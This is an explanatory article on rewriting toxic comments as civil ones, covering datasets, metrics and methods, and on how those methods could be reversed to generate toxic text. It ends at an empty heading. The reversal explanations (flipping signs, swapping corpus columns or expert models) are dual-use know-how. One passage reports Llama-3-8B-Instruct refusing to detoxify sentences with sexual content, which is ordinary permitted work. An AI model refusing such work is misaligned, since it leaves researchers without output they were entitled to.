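# Withholding toxic generation in text style transfer research

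## How toxic comments are rewritten as civil ones

Text style transfer automatically rewrites a text in another style while keeping its content the same. Since 2018 researchers have used it to turn rude online comments into civil ones, usually so that a website could suggest milder wording before a comment is posted. A model that can do this may also be able to make civil comments rude, so its builders have to decide whether to test for that ability and what to publish if they find it.

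*Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) defines the task as rewriting a text x in style S as a new text in a different style S′, while keeping the content that does not depend on style. For example, "Shut up! the video is starting!" becomes "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly." The paper's notation for this operation is S→S′, and swapping the styles gives the inverse, S′→S. The transfer direction is the choice of input and output styles. Detoxification, or civil rephrasing, turns toxic text into civil or neutral text, and toxification does the reverse.

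Researchers favour one direction of transfer for some styles. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers and lists the common tasks. It uses two-headed arrows between formal and informal text and between positive and negative reviews, but a one-way arrow from offensive to non-offensive text.

"Style" also has a looser meaning here than in linguistics. Most of this research starts from two collections of text and treats whatever differs between them as style and whatever they share as content, so even a restaurant review's verdict on the food counts as style. This matters for toxicity because toxic comments tend to be negative about their subject as well as rude, so a model may change the opinion along with the tone. In *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) found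 that CAE-T5, the model they trained on news comments, tended to turn attacks into statements of support, where a person would have written polite disagreement.

### Training with pairs and training with labels

The most direct way to teach a model to rewrite comments is to train it on a parallel corpus, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same content in two styles. The task then looks much like machine translation. But nobody publishes a rude comment alongside a polite version, so someone has to write the polite versions.

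Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, paid crowd workers to do it. They took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources (Reddit, Twitter and a dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective toxicity scorer) and gave each sentence to three workers. The work ran in three stages:

1. A worker rewrites the sentence so that it no longer sounds offensive but means the same, or declares that this is impossible.
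2. Other workers judge whether the two versions mean the same thing.
3. Others again check the new version for offence or swear words.

Workers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. The option to decline mattered because in a sentence like "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" the insult is most of the message, and a worker who had to rewrite it would have submitted something useless. About three in five sentences remained in the finished corpus, which contains 12,610 toxic sentences with 20,437 civil versions and cost $811.55.

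Most of the rewriting was light. Workers made an average of 1.36 changes per sentence, and more than a fifth of the changes in the Reddit and Twitter material only deleted or replaced a common swear word. Some workers went beyond the instructions and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on these pairs learns the workers' idea of civility, including their avoidance of such neutral words.

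Laugier and colleagues had tried to collect pairs a year earlier, with less success. They sent 500 toxic sentences to five annotators each and got 427 usable rewrites out of 2,500 answers. So they used unpaired texts, which carry only a style label. These came from Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments posted between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had released 1.8 million of these comments with crowd ratings of toxicity.

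To get training data, Laugier and colleagues trained a classifier on the ratings, then split the comments into sentences and scored each one. They labeled sentences scoring above 0.9 as toxic and those below 0.1 as civil, and discarded the rest. That left about 90,000 toxic sentences and 5.7 million civil ones. The toxic sentences aren't paired with civil versions, so CAE-T5 learns by repairing damaged sentences and by turning its own rewrites back into the originals.

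### What counts as toxic

The labels in both datasets are the opinions of crowd workers. Borkan and colleagues define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation, and they call the judgment "inherently complex and subjective". Each rater marked a comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic. According to Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page, the toxicity value in the released data is the fraction of raters who applied the label. Researchers usually call a comment toxic when that fraction is at least half, and about 8% of the comments meet this threshold.

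In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) reports that two thirds of the comments he studied had exactly four raters, who saw each comment without the one it was replying to. Two of the four votes are enough to label a comment toxic but one is not, so one rater's mood can decide the label.

Detoxification researchers usually train a classifier on the crowd votes and count a sentence as toxic if it scores above a cut-off they choose. The cut-off was 0.9 for the toxic set in CAE-T5 and 0.8 for the sentences that Logacheva and colleagues sent out for rewriting.

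The exact line between toxic and civil comments matters little for flagrant abuse, but flagrant abuse is a small part of what people object to. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 39% of participants' ratings were "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and 8% were "very" or "extremely" toxic. Participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

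Carelessness explains little of the disagreement between annotators, who often read a post the same way but have different thresholds for calling it hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones.

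Toxicity ratings also depend on who is reading. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings from members of the group a comment targets with ratings from outsiders. The two differ significantly, but the direction varies by group. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

Language models used in place of crowd raters also misjudge toxicity. Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026, and Yue tested seven language models as possible successors. All seven wrongly treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. A detoxification system judged by such a model could presumably improve its score by changing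 pronouns.

Strict cut-offs keep most comments whose toxicity is disputed out of the training data. The classifier behind CAE-T5 was right about 95% of the sentences it labeled toxic, but it detected only 38% of the toxic ones. This causes a problem when somebody uses the tool. Laugier and colleagues concluded that comments made up entirely of insults or threats have no civil version, so a rewriting tool has to be useful for milder comments, which are the ones people disagree about.

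### Three measures of a rewrite

Logacheva and colleagues ran several systems on the sentence "your types of examples are idiotic." One that deletes offensive words returned an incomplete sentence, "your types of examples are." Another, CondBERT, turned the criticism into praise, returning "your types of examples are very interesting." The model they had trained on their own pairs of toxic and civil sentences removed the insult but kept the criticism, returning "Your types of examples are not good."

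Researchers automatically score the rewrites on transfer accuracy, content similarity and fluency. Transfer accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the intended style. Content similarity measures how much of the input's meaning survives. Usually a model converts the input and the output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Fluency is often measured by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, and lower values are taken to mean more fluent text. The same measures apply to toxification, except that transfer accuracy uses a different target style.

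A single score is not enough to judge how well a system rewrites toxic comments, as two systems that do no rewriting show. One copies its input, and the other ignores its input and returns a random civil comment. Laugier and colleagues scored both on their toxic test sentences, alongside human rewriters, CAE-T5 and an earlier model called Style Transformer.

| System | Transfer accuracy | Content similarity | Perplexity | Geometric mean |
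|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0.005 |
| Random civil comment | 100% | 20% | 6.6 | 0.311 |
| Style Transformer (conditional version) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 47.2 | 0.242 |
| Human rewriters | 82.0% | 73.8% | 9.2 | 0.404 |
| CAE-T5 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.2 | 0.466 |

The copier has a perfect similarity score, and the random system has perfect accuracy. Both look fluent because people wrote every sentence they return. If a paper reported only accuracy and fluency, the random system would rank above the human rewriters.

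The last column combines the three measures as a geometric mean, the cube root of accuracy × similarity × (1 ÷ perplexity). A near-zero value on any one measure lowers this score more than it would lower a plain average. A plain average of accuracy and similarity would still give the copier 50%.

Still, the random civil comment beats Style Transformer on the combined score, even though Style Transformer tries to rewrite the toxic comment. This happens because perplexity has no upper limit. Style Transformer's clumsy sentences have about seven times the perplexity of real comments, which outweighs a similarity score more than three times that of the random comment. Jin and colleagues point out that perplexity also favours short sentences and common words, which may help explain why CAE-T5 scored higher than the human rewriters.

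Logacheva and colleagues instead use a score they call J, which multiplies the three measures after replacing perplexity with the share of outputs that a grammar classifier accepts, so all three lie between 0 and 1. Taking a cube root doesn't change a ranking, so J can rank systems differently from the geometric mean only because it replaces perplexity. Copying the input gets a J of 0.02. A system that looks up an existing civil sentence on a similar subject gets 0.31, with 97% accuracy and a similarity of 0.36. The human rewrites get 0.66 and the best model gets 0.68.

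Later work computes the product for each sentence and then averages, and Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, give the formula in that form:

J = (1/n) × Σ (style score × similarity × fluency), summed over n outputs.

The combined score depends on whether accuracy and similarity are multiplied before or after averaging. Suppose a system copies half its inputs and answers the rest with random civil comments. Using the table's figures, its average accuracy is 50% and its average similarity is 60%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.30. Multiplying the two scores for each sentence first gives zero for every copy and 0.20 for every random comment, which average to 0.10. The second figure is fairer because the system never produced a good rewrite.

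None of these scores can safely replace reading the outputs. When Logacheva and colleagues had assessors check 200 test sentences, CondBERT, with a J of 0.62, produced an acceptable rewrite 15% of the time. Their own model, with a J only slightly higher, did so 76% of the time. Across the systems they checked, J hardly correlated with human judgments. Protasov and colleagues found a similar weakness in a newer fluency measure, which counts the character sequences an output shares with a human-written reference. It had almost no correlation with human ratings in five of nine languages, including English. Neural measures that also take the original sentence into account did better, though their agreement with human ratings was still only weak to moderate. A low J is good evidence that a system fails, but a high J is much weaker evidence that it works, in either direction.

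### Dual use

Dual use means that the same research or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard example in style transfer is changing a text's sentiment, rather than its toxicity. A model that does this can make a gloomy chatbot cheerful, but most papers on the task train and test on Yelp and Amazon reviews. A business could use the same model on such reviews to turn complaints about itself into praise, or praise for a competitor into complaints. Jin and colleagues call such tasks a "double-sided sword" and urge their field to raise serious concern about sentiment transfer.

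They classify rewriting abusive language as a beneficial use, but Mukherjee and Dušek warn that people can misuse the same technology to generate hateful and offensive text. It is hard to see a technical reason for treating the two tasks differently. In the survey's list, review sentiment has a two-headed arrow and toxicity has a one-headed arrow, and the ethical classification seems to follow that difference.

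## Why a model that removes toxicity can also add it

Researchers want detoxification models only to remove toxicity, but most of their methods can also add it. Some models learn to make comments civil by first making civil comments toxic. Others use a deliberately toxic model to help select each word. In several cases, changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the published equation makes the method add toxicity instead. Methods differ in how closely the two abilities are linked and in what a developer could remove before release.

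### One function for both directions

CAE-T5, which Laugier and colleagues trained on unpaired news comments, is a single function f(x, a), where x is the sentence to rewrite and a is the style the output should have, either toxic or civil. The function detoxifies a toxic sentence when a = civil and toxifies a civil sentence when a = toxic. If x already has style a, the function can return x unchanged.

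The function has two halves, both taken from T5, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. An encoder reads x and condenses it into a list of numbers. A decoder then writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using that list and the tokens it has written so far. Only the decoder receives the desired style, through a control code, which is a fixed sequence of tokens at the start of its text. In CAE-T5, the code is the name of the style followed by a colon. To reverse the direction, a user changes only this code. Both directions use the same roughly 800 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

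CAE-T5 is trained to repair damaged sentences and to recover original sentences from its own rewrites. Each task has its own loss, a penalty that training is designed to reduce. Both losses are the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct sentence, so the loss falls as that probability rises.

The denoising loss, with words in place of some of the paper's symbols, is

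L_DAE = E[−log p(x | damaged(x), own(x))]

where own(x) is the style that x already has and E is the average over the training sentences. To damage a sentence, the training program picks 15% of its tokens at random. It blanks out nine in ten of these and replaces the rest with random tokens. The model then has to restore the original, with the control code naming the original's style. This teaches it to write toxic sentences after the toxic code and civil sentences after the civil code.

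Denoising never changes a sentence's style, however. For that, Laugier and colleagues add a cycle-consistency loss:

L_CC = E[−log p(x | f(x, other(x)), own(x))]

where other(x) is the style that x does not have. The model rewrites x in the other style and then has to recover x from its own rewrite. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, with equal weights.

Suppose the training program picks the civil comment "all of canada is paying for that decision." (The sentence is really from the paper's test set.) One training step then goes like this:

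1. The model receives the comment with a token or two missing, along with the civil code. The denoising loss is high if the model gives the original comment a low probability.
2. The model receives the intact comment with the toxic code and writes a toxic version. The finished model's version was "all of canada is paying for that stupid decision."
3. The model receives its own toxic version with the civil code. The cycle-consistency loss is high if the model gives the original comment a low probability.
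4. The program adds the two losses and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

The model learns detoxification in step 3, where it trains on a toxic input paired with a civil target. That training depends on step 2, where the model generates the toxic input.

When the program picks a toxic comment instead of a civil one, the model writes a civil version and then has to recover the toxic original from it. This trains it directly to toxify text, with a real person's toxic comment as the target. Only the civil comments teach it to detoxify.

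Each kind of lesson depends on the other. The adjustment in step 4 does not extend to step 2, because the algorithm treats the toxic version as fixed text, so the model gets better at step 2 only by learning from toxic comments. Presumably, more realistic toxic versions are also better practice material for detoxification.

CAE-T5 was trained for 88,900 steps over 19 hours, alternating between batches of 64 civil sentences and batches of 64 toxic ones. By that count, it generated about 2.8 million toxic versions of civil sentences during training.

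### Is the round trip necessary?

Two experiments suggest that training the model to convert text to the other style and back improves its rewrites. When Laugier and colleagues set the weight of the cycle-consistency loss to zero in preliminary tests, the model kept little of the original content. Doubling the weight made the model keep too much of the content and change the style less often.

The other experiment comes from *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi, 2018), the first paper to treat offensive language as a style transfer problem. It used a much smaller model, trained at IBM with a similar round trip. On Twitter data, removing the loss for the return trip raised the perplexity of the rewrites from 163 to 258. Without either that loss or attention, the mechanism that gives the decoder access to individual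 words of the input, perplexity reached 752 and content similarity fell from 0.947 to 0.876. Transfer accuracy rose to 100%, because training now rewarded little besides satisfying the style classifier.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of training the model to add toxicity. Dropping the loss also removes training in detoxification, and losing that alone could explain the worse results.

The IBM model's training also rewards toxification more explicitly than CAE-T5's does. It uses a classifier to check whether each rewrite has the intended style, and the loss covers rewrites in both directions. The model therefore lowers its loss by turning inoffensive sentences into ones that the classifier labels offensive. Melnyk and colleagues note that their method can transfer text in both directions, though they wanted only one of them.

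Deleting the toxic control code would not stop CAE-T5 from adding toxicity. The code consists of ordinary words, and both directions share the parameters that store what the model has learned about toxic writing. A developer could instead use the finished model to write civil versions of many toxic comments, train a new model to turn the toxic comments into the civil versions, and release only the new model.

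Some evidence suggests that training on machine-written pairs works. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained on synthetic English pairs did about as well on automatic measures as models trained on human-written pairs, and better in human evaluation. But a large language model wrote those synthetic pairs. CAE-T5 would be a poor source of training pairs, since human raters judged only 13% of its civil rewrites successful on style, fluency and content together.

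### Swapping the columns of a parallel corpus

A model trained on a parallel corpus starts out one-way. Training raises p(civil version | toxic sentence) for each pair, and the model has no control code for requesting anything else. *DetoxLLM* (2024), for example, fine-tunes several existing models, training them further on a smaller, specialised dataset, to turn toxic text directly into non-toxic text.

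The corpus can train a model in either direction. If someone swaps the two columns and trains again, the same procedure raises p(toxic sentence | civil version) and produces a model that adds toxicity. This requires no new data.

The swapped corpus has one advantage over the original in that a toxification model would learn to imitate real toxic comments. A detoxification model trained on the corpus of Logacheva and colleagues learns to imitate sentences written by paid crowd workers.

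Parallel data also gives better results, so researchers have good reason to make more of it. According to *MultiParaDetox* (2024), models fine-tuned on English pairs outperformed earlier methods that used unpaired text. The same paper adapts the collection procedure to other languages and provides pairs in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. Each new corpus can also be reversed to train a model that adds toxicity.

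Withholding the corpus would make retraining harder but wouldn't prevent it. If a developer releases a good one-way detoxification model, someone could use it to write civil versions of any collection of toxic comments, then train a new model on those pairs in reverse, with the civil version as input and the toxic comment as output. CAE-T5 uses the same technique on its toxic batches.

Some recent work generates toxic text on purpose. *CausalDetox* (2026), a method for making language models less toxic, asks a language model to write both a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence in a dataset as part of preparing the data. The pairs are meant to differ mainly in toxicity, so that researchers can study its effect separately from that of the subject matter.

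### Moving a sentence between styles

Other methods treat style as a direction in space. In *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar (2022) trained an autoencoder, a model that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the sentence from them. Their model, EPAAE, uses 128 numbers, so each sentence is a point in a 128-dimensional space called the latent space.

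EPAAE learns from unlabeled text. During training, the program adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each word, which encourages the model to place sentences with similar words and similar styles near each other. Labels come in only afterwards. The researchers take sentences in style A and sentences in style B and compute the average point of each group, m_A and m_B. To change the style of a sentence at point z, they compute

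z′ = z + k(m_B − m_A)

and have the model turn z′ back into words. The paper prints the two averages in the opposite order, which appears to be a slip, since that would push a sentence away from the target style.

The number k controls the strength and direction of the change. A positive k moves the sentence toward style B, and a negative k moves it toward style A. In an example from restaurant reviews, A is negative and B is positive. At k = −1, EPAAE left "food was excellent and service was fast" unchanged. At k = −2, the output called the food "undercooked", and at k = −2.5 it became "food was undercooked and service was not fine at food". The larger step changed the opinion more completely but made the English worse.

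A symmetrical formula doesn't guarantee equal success in both directions. Narasimhan and colleagues also worked with pairs of sentences that either agree with or contradict each other. One version of EPAAE turned agreement into contradiction 74% of the time, but contradiction into agreement only 23%. They explain that almost any change to one sentence can create a contradiction, while only a precise change can make it agree with the other.

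They did not test toxicity, although their ethics statement gives turning non-toxic text toxic as an example of misuse. It is therefore unknown whether toxicity would behave like sentiment in this space. If it did, a developer could do little to remove the harmful direction, because the line between the two averages is not stored in the model and anyone with the model and some labeled sentences could recompute it.

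### Toxic models as working parts

In some systems, toxic text generation is a component. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, built a system that steers a language model while it continues a piece of text. It uses three models:

- a base model, which writes the text (GPT-2 in most of the experiments);
- an expert, which is a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments;
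- an anti-expert, which is a copy fine-tuned on about 160,000 toxic comments.

At every step, each model gives each possible next token a score. Call the three sets of scores s, s⁺ and s⁻. The system chooses the next token from the distribution

P = softmax(s + α(s⁺ − s⁻))

where softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. This amounts to multiplying the base model's probability for each token by (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^α and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the steering.

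Suppose there are only two possible next words, a neutral one and an insult, and the base model gives each 50%. The expert gives the neutral word two thirds, and the anti-expert gives the insult two thirds. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is then 2 for the neutral word and ½ for the insult. With α = 2, the value used for detoxification, the system multiplies the neutral word's probability by 4 and the insult's by ¼. After rescaling, the neutral word has 94% and the insult 6%. With α = −2, the insult has 94% and the neutral word 6%.

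Liu and colleagues used both positive and negative values of α to steer sentiment. With experts trained on positive and negative film reviews and neutral prompts, α = 3.2 made 94% of continuations positive, and α = −3.2 made 96% negative. When the prompt had the opposite sentiment to the target, steering toward negativity succeeded 64% of the time and steering toward positivity 36%. They suspect that it is easier to turn positive text negative than the reverse. For toxicity, they reported results only for positive values of α. The sentiment results make it likely, but do not show, that a negative value would produce toxic text.

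The toxic model also contributes more to reducing toxicity than the non-toxic one. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and counted how often Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic.

| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 steered by the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
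| GPT-2 steered by both, large version | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments barely helped by itself. Steering away from a toxic model, the anti-expert, helped a great deal, though the text was less fluent without the non-toxic expert. A developer who left out the anti-expert would therefore lose most of the benefit. Keeping it private would not stop others from rebuilding it, because the system needed only about 650 toxic comments and a few minutes of training to reduce toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier method.

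DExperts continues a text, so reversing it would produce new toxic text. Toxification in the strict sense also has to preserve the content of an input. Liu and colleagues roughly adapted the method to rewriting, again with sentiment. With α = −3.5, it turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into a claim that oat milk is toxic and bad for the environment. With a positive α, it turned a review that praised the food and complained about rude staff into "A very nice restaurant", losing most of the content.

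Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, developed the idea into a proper rewriting method. MaRCo uses an expert and an anti-expert that can fill in missing words, and it works in two stages. In the first, it hides each word in turn and compares the two models' predictions for the gap:

d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large d means the two models predict very different words in that position. MaRCo masks the words whose d is more than 1.2 times the sentence's average. One rewrite of "Just talk like a white person" replaces "white" with "good".

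This stage has no direction. If someone swaps the expert and the anti-expert, the two halves of the formula change places and d stays the same. The direction comes from the second stage, which writes the new sentence using

P = softmax(s + α₁s⁺ − α₂s⁻)

The base model receives the original sentence, which makes it more likely to copy, while the other two receive the masked version and raise or lower the probability of particular words. The chosen weights were 1.5 for the non-toxic expert and between 4.25 and 5 for the toxic anti-expert, so the anti-expert counts about three times as much. Swapping the two models would make toxic words more likely. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that MaRCo could be used this way, but they give no results for it, and weights that suit detoxification may not suit the reverse.

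"Detoxifying Text with MaRCo" compares its method with two older systems, ParaGeDi and CondBERT. ParaGeDi steers a paraphrasing model with a second model that has control codes for toxic and non-toxic text, so, like MaRCo, it could be steered toward either. CondBERT finds toxic words and replaces them, which makes it harder to reverse.

### Reversing the objective

The most recent of these methods needs no toxic model, no toxic training data and no training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) introduces TIDE, which adjusts the input of an existing language model each time someone uses it. The model converts every token of a prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and TIDE changes these numbers slightly until the model's continuation is no longer toxic.

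It treats toxicity as a function to minimise:

Φ(X) = h(f(X))

Here X stands for the embeddings of the prompt, f(X) is the continuation that the model writes, and h is an outside scorer such as Perspective, which rates the continuation from 0 to 1. The gradient of Φ, the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, would show which way to move X. But Perspective returns only a score, so TIDE has to estimate the gradient by trial and error. It nudges the embeddings in N random directions, scores the continuation each time, and averages the nudges according to how much each one raised or lowered the score:

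g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) ÷ μ] × Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a random direction and μ is the size of the nudge. Since g points toward higher toxicity, TIDE moves the other way:

X_new = X − ηg

where η is the size of the step. TIDE also limits how far the embeddings can drift from the original, and it stops as soon as the score falls below 0.5.

Given three tries at each of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 63.9% of them. TIDE cut this to 0.3%, in about three rounds of adjustment on average. It changed the embeddings so little that they still corresponded to the same words. The 0.3% figure overstates TIDE's success, because TIDE used Perspective both to steer the model and to score the results. With a different scorer, TIDE still produced less toxic text than competing methods at similar perplexity.

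Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the method could be reversed by minimising 1 − Φ(X) or by moving up the gradient instead of down. These are equivalent, since subtracting Φ from a constant only flips the sign of its gradient. They see little malicious value in this, because TIDE works on pretrained models that only continue a text. Their baseline gives this argument some support, since the model already responds to 64% of provocative prompts with something toxic, which leaves an attacker little to gain. The argument is weaker for ordinary prompts, where the starting rate is lower, and the paper has no experiment with the sign reversed. Like DExperts, a reversed TIDE would write toxic continuations, and nothing in the method would make it preserve the content of a civil comment.

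TIDE has no harmful part that a developer could remove. Its only parts that concern toxicity are a minus sign and a scorer, and moderators need scorers like this to find toxic comments.

### How the methods compare

None of these papers tests removing the harmful direction, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on how each method works.

| Method | Where the harmful direction comes from | Could a developer remove it before release? |
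|---|---|---|
| CAE-T5 and the 2018 IBM model | Training by-product, which the user selects with a control code or style label | Not from the model itself, but a one-way model trained on its civil rewrites could replace it |
| Model trained on a parallel corpus | Retraining away, with the columns swapped | The model is already one-way, and withholding the corpus makes retraining harder |
| EPAAE | Change of sign (shown for sentiment, not toxicity) | No, because anyone with the model and labeled sentences can recompute the direction |
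| DExperts | Component, plus a change of sign | Only by withholding the anti-expert, and then nobody else can run the method as published |
| MaRCo | Component, plus an exchange of the two models | Only by withholding the anti-expert, with the same cost |
| TIDE | Change of sign | No, because it has no toxic component |

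## What researchers leave out, and what they say about it

Papers on detoxification seldom report how well their models can add toxicity. Leaving out that result does not change the model, and it is only one of several ways to hold something back. A detoxification paper can withhold five things:

- training in the harmful direction, so that the model never learns to write toxic text;
- automatic scores for toxification;
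- ratings by people who read the toxic rewrites;
- printed examples of toxic rewrites;
- the means of producing them, such as code, data or a finished model.

Training determines whether a model can generate toxic text, and releasing the means to do so determines who else can. Publishing scores, ratings and examples only affects what readers know about that ability. Researchers make these decisions separately. One team refused to score its model's toxic output but published the code. Another published scores and examples of toxic rewrites but had people rate only the civil ones.

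Researchers' reasons for leaving out toxic output also vary. Some say it would be harmful, while others see no use for it. The difference matters to anyone who later has a use for toxic output, such as a moderator who needs toxic comments to test a filter, because an ethical objection might be a reason to hold back, but a lack of interest is not. Some researchers give no reason, and then the best clue is how they treat styles that nobody considers harmful.

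### One refusal on grounds of harm

The clearest refusal comes from Ruiter, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Social Media Content for Self-Supervised Style Transfer*. They trained their model, 3ST, separately on three tasks and made a different choice about direction for each:

- For sentiment in restaurant reviews, they scored both directions.
- For formality, they scored only informal to formal, which they call "the most common use-case".
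- For civil rephrasing, they scored only toxic to neutral, because generating toxic content "would pose a harmful application of our system".

The results tables show only one direction each for formality and civil rephrasing. Only the stated reasons show that the team left out formal-to-informal transfer for convenience and civil-to-toxic transfer on principle. The team had the data to test the omitted formality direction, since it could have made its 2,100 formal test sentences informal.

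3ST learns both directions of every task. It starts with two unpaired collections, such as toxic comments and neutral ones, and searches them for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. It keeps a pair only if each sentence is the other's closest match on two similarity measures. It then trains on these pairs in both directions, with a label for the target style at the start of the input.

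Most sentences have no good match. For these, the model generates its own version in the other style and learns to turn that version back into the original. So, like CAE-T5, it learns to write neutral comments by first making neutral comments toxic. When Ruiter and colleagues removed this step, the combined score for civil rephrasing fell from 39.0 to 22.8 out of 100. That experiment removed the generated versions in both styles, so it does not show how much the toxic ones contributed.

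The team therefore withheld scores, human ratings and examples for toxic generation, but still trained the model to do it. The team also published its code along with the model's predictions, and anyone who trains 3ST with that code gets a model that works in both directions.

The paper may still include one measurement of the toxic direction. An appendix reports how often a classifier assigned the versions that 3ST generated for itself during training to the intended style. For civil rephrasing, this share rose from 8.2% to about 82%. The paper does not separate the two directions. If the figure covers both, as the training does, part of it measures toxification, but readers can't tell which part.

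### Omissions for lack of interest

Melnyk and colleagues, who built the 2018 IBM model, reported results only for making offensive text inoffensive, though their method works in both directions. They said this was the direction they were "interested in" and gave no ethical reason.

The researchers made the choice before they had any results. Their training data contained more than 30 times as many inoffensive sentences as offensive ones. They write that this imbalance is not a problem because they want the best possible transfer into inoffensive language. The shortage of offensive examples could well have been a problem for transfer in the opposite direction. Their validation and test sets contain only offensive sentences, so scoring that direction would have required a new test set.

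Laugier and colleagues gave almost the same reason for playing down toxification, but they measured it anyway. The main tables for CAE-T5 and the human ratings, for which five crowd workers judged each rewrite of 100 toxic comments, cover only the toxic-to-civil direction. An appendix gives automatic scores for the civil-to-toxic direction and prints 15 civil comments with their toxic rewrites. The main text discusses that direction in two sentences, which describe it as having "limited interest for online platforms" but worth a warning because of its potential for misuse.

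These results are presumably in an appendix because of the low interest, and the paper includes them because of the risk of misuse. A year later, Ruiter and colleagues cited the same kind of risk as a reason not to report such results.

Laugier and colleagues gave the 3ST team their toxic test set, and the 3ST paper uses it to compare 3ST with their model, CAE-T5. The combined automatic scores were nearly equal, at 39.8 for CAE-T5 and 39.0 for 3ST. Human raters judged 17% of CAE-T5's rewrites successful and 21% of 3ST's. The published results include toxification scores for only one of the models, so they can't be used to compare the two on that task.

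### Both directions for sentiment, one for toxicity

In other papers, researchers tested sentiment transfer in both directions but toxicity transfer in only one, without explaining the difference. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaGeDi and CondBERT, two systems that later work uses for comparison. The researchers tested both systems on restaurant reviews and averaged the results for positive to negative and negative to positive. For toxicity, they tested only toxic to civil, using 10,000 sentences chosen because a classifier had rated them the most toxic.

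The researchers had material for the reverse test. Their training data contained 154,771 toxic sentences and the same number of neutral ones, drawn at random from a larger set. Setting aside some neutral sentences for testing would have taken little work.

An ethical concern could explain the difference, but Dale and colleagues may also have followed the usual practice for each task. They ran the sentiment experiment to compare their models with other work on style transfer, because detoxification was not yet well established as a task. Testing sentiment in both directions was normal in that work, and the CAE-T5 and 3ST papers do it too.

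In their ethical statement, under the heading "Toxification of Texts", the researchers accept that models like theirs could in principle make neutral text toxic, but argue that at least CondBERT would do it badly. They don't describe the missing test as a precaution. They released their code and data.

In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) made the same choice with newer models. They tested GPT-3.5 and a range of open models on sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and on detoxification in English and Hindi. They averaged the sentiment results over both directions, but for detoxification they "focused on the single task" of turning toxic text into clean text and gave no reason.

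Here the reverse test would have needed no new data. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of texts with the same content in different styles, with 500 pairs reserved for testing. The researchers could have used the clean half of each test pair as the input. Most of the models would not have needed retraining either, because the researchers mainly gave them written instructions, sometimes with a few examples.

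The team probably did not overlook the risk. Two of its three members, Mukherjee and Dušek, also wrote the 2024 overview of style transfer that warns about people using the technology to generate hateful text. But the ethics statement in the evaluation paper covers only transparency, privacy, bias and misinformation, not toxification. The team may have had an ethical reason that they did not write down.

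The team also left human ratings out of the toxicity task, even in the harmless direction. People rated 50 rewrites from each of the best models for the sentiment task only, while GPT-4 rated samples from both tasks. The main text doesn't explain this either. The team may have wanted to spare colleagues from reading toxic comments, or to save time.

In this 2024 test, the only restriction that stopped a model from rewriting text applied to making text civil. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave no usable output on the detoxification task, though the researchers had not asked it to refuse. In a typical response, it said it could not detoxify a sentence with sexual content. Its results for that task are blank in the tables.

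Researchers who test both directions also withhold information if they report only the average. Liu and colleagues, who built DExperts, found that steering positive text toward negativity worked much more often than the reverse, a difference that a single average would have hidden. A paper that reported only the average for toxicity would likewise leave readers unsure how well the model worked in either direction.

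### How harmless styles compare

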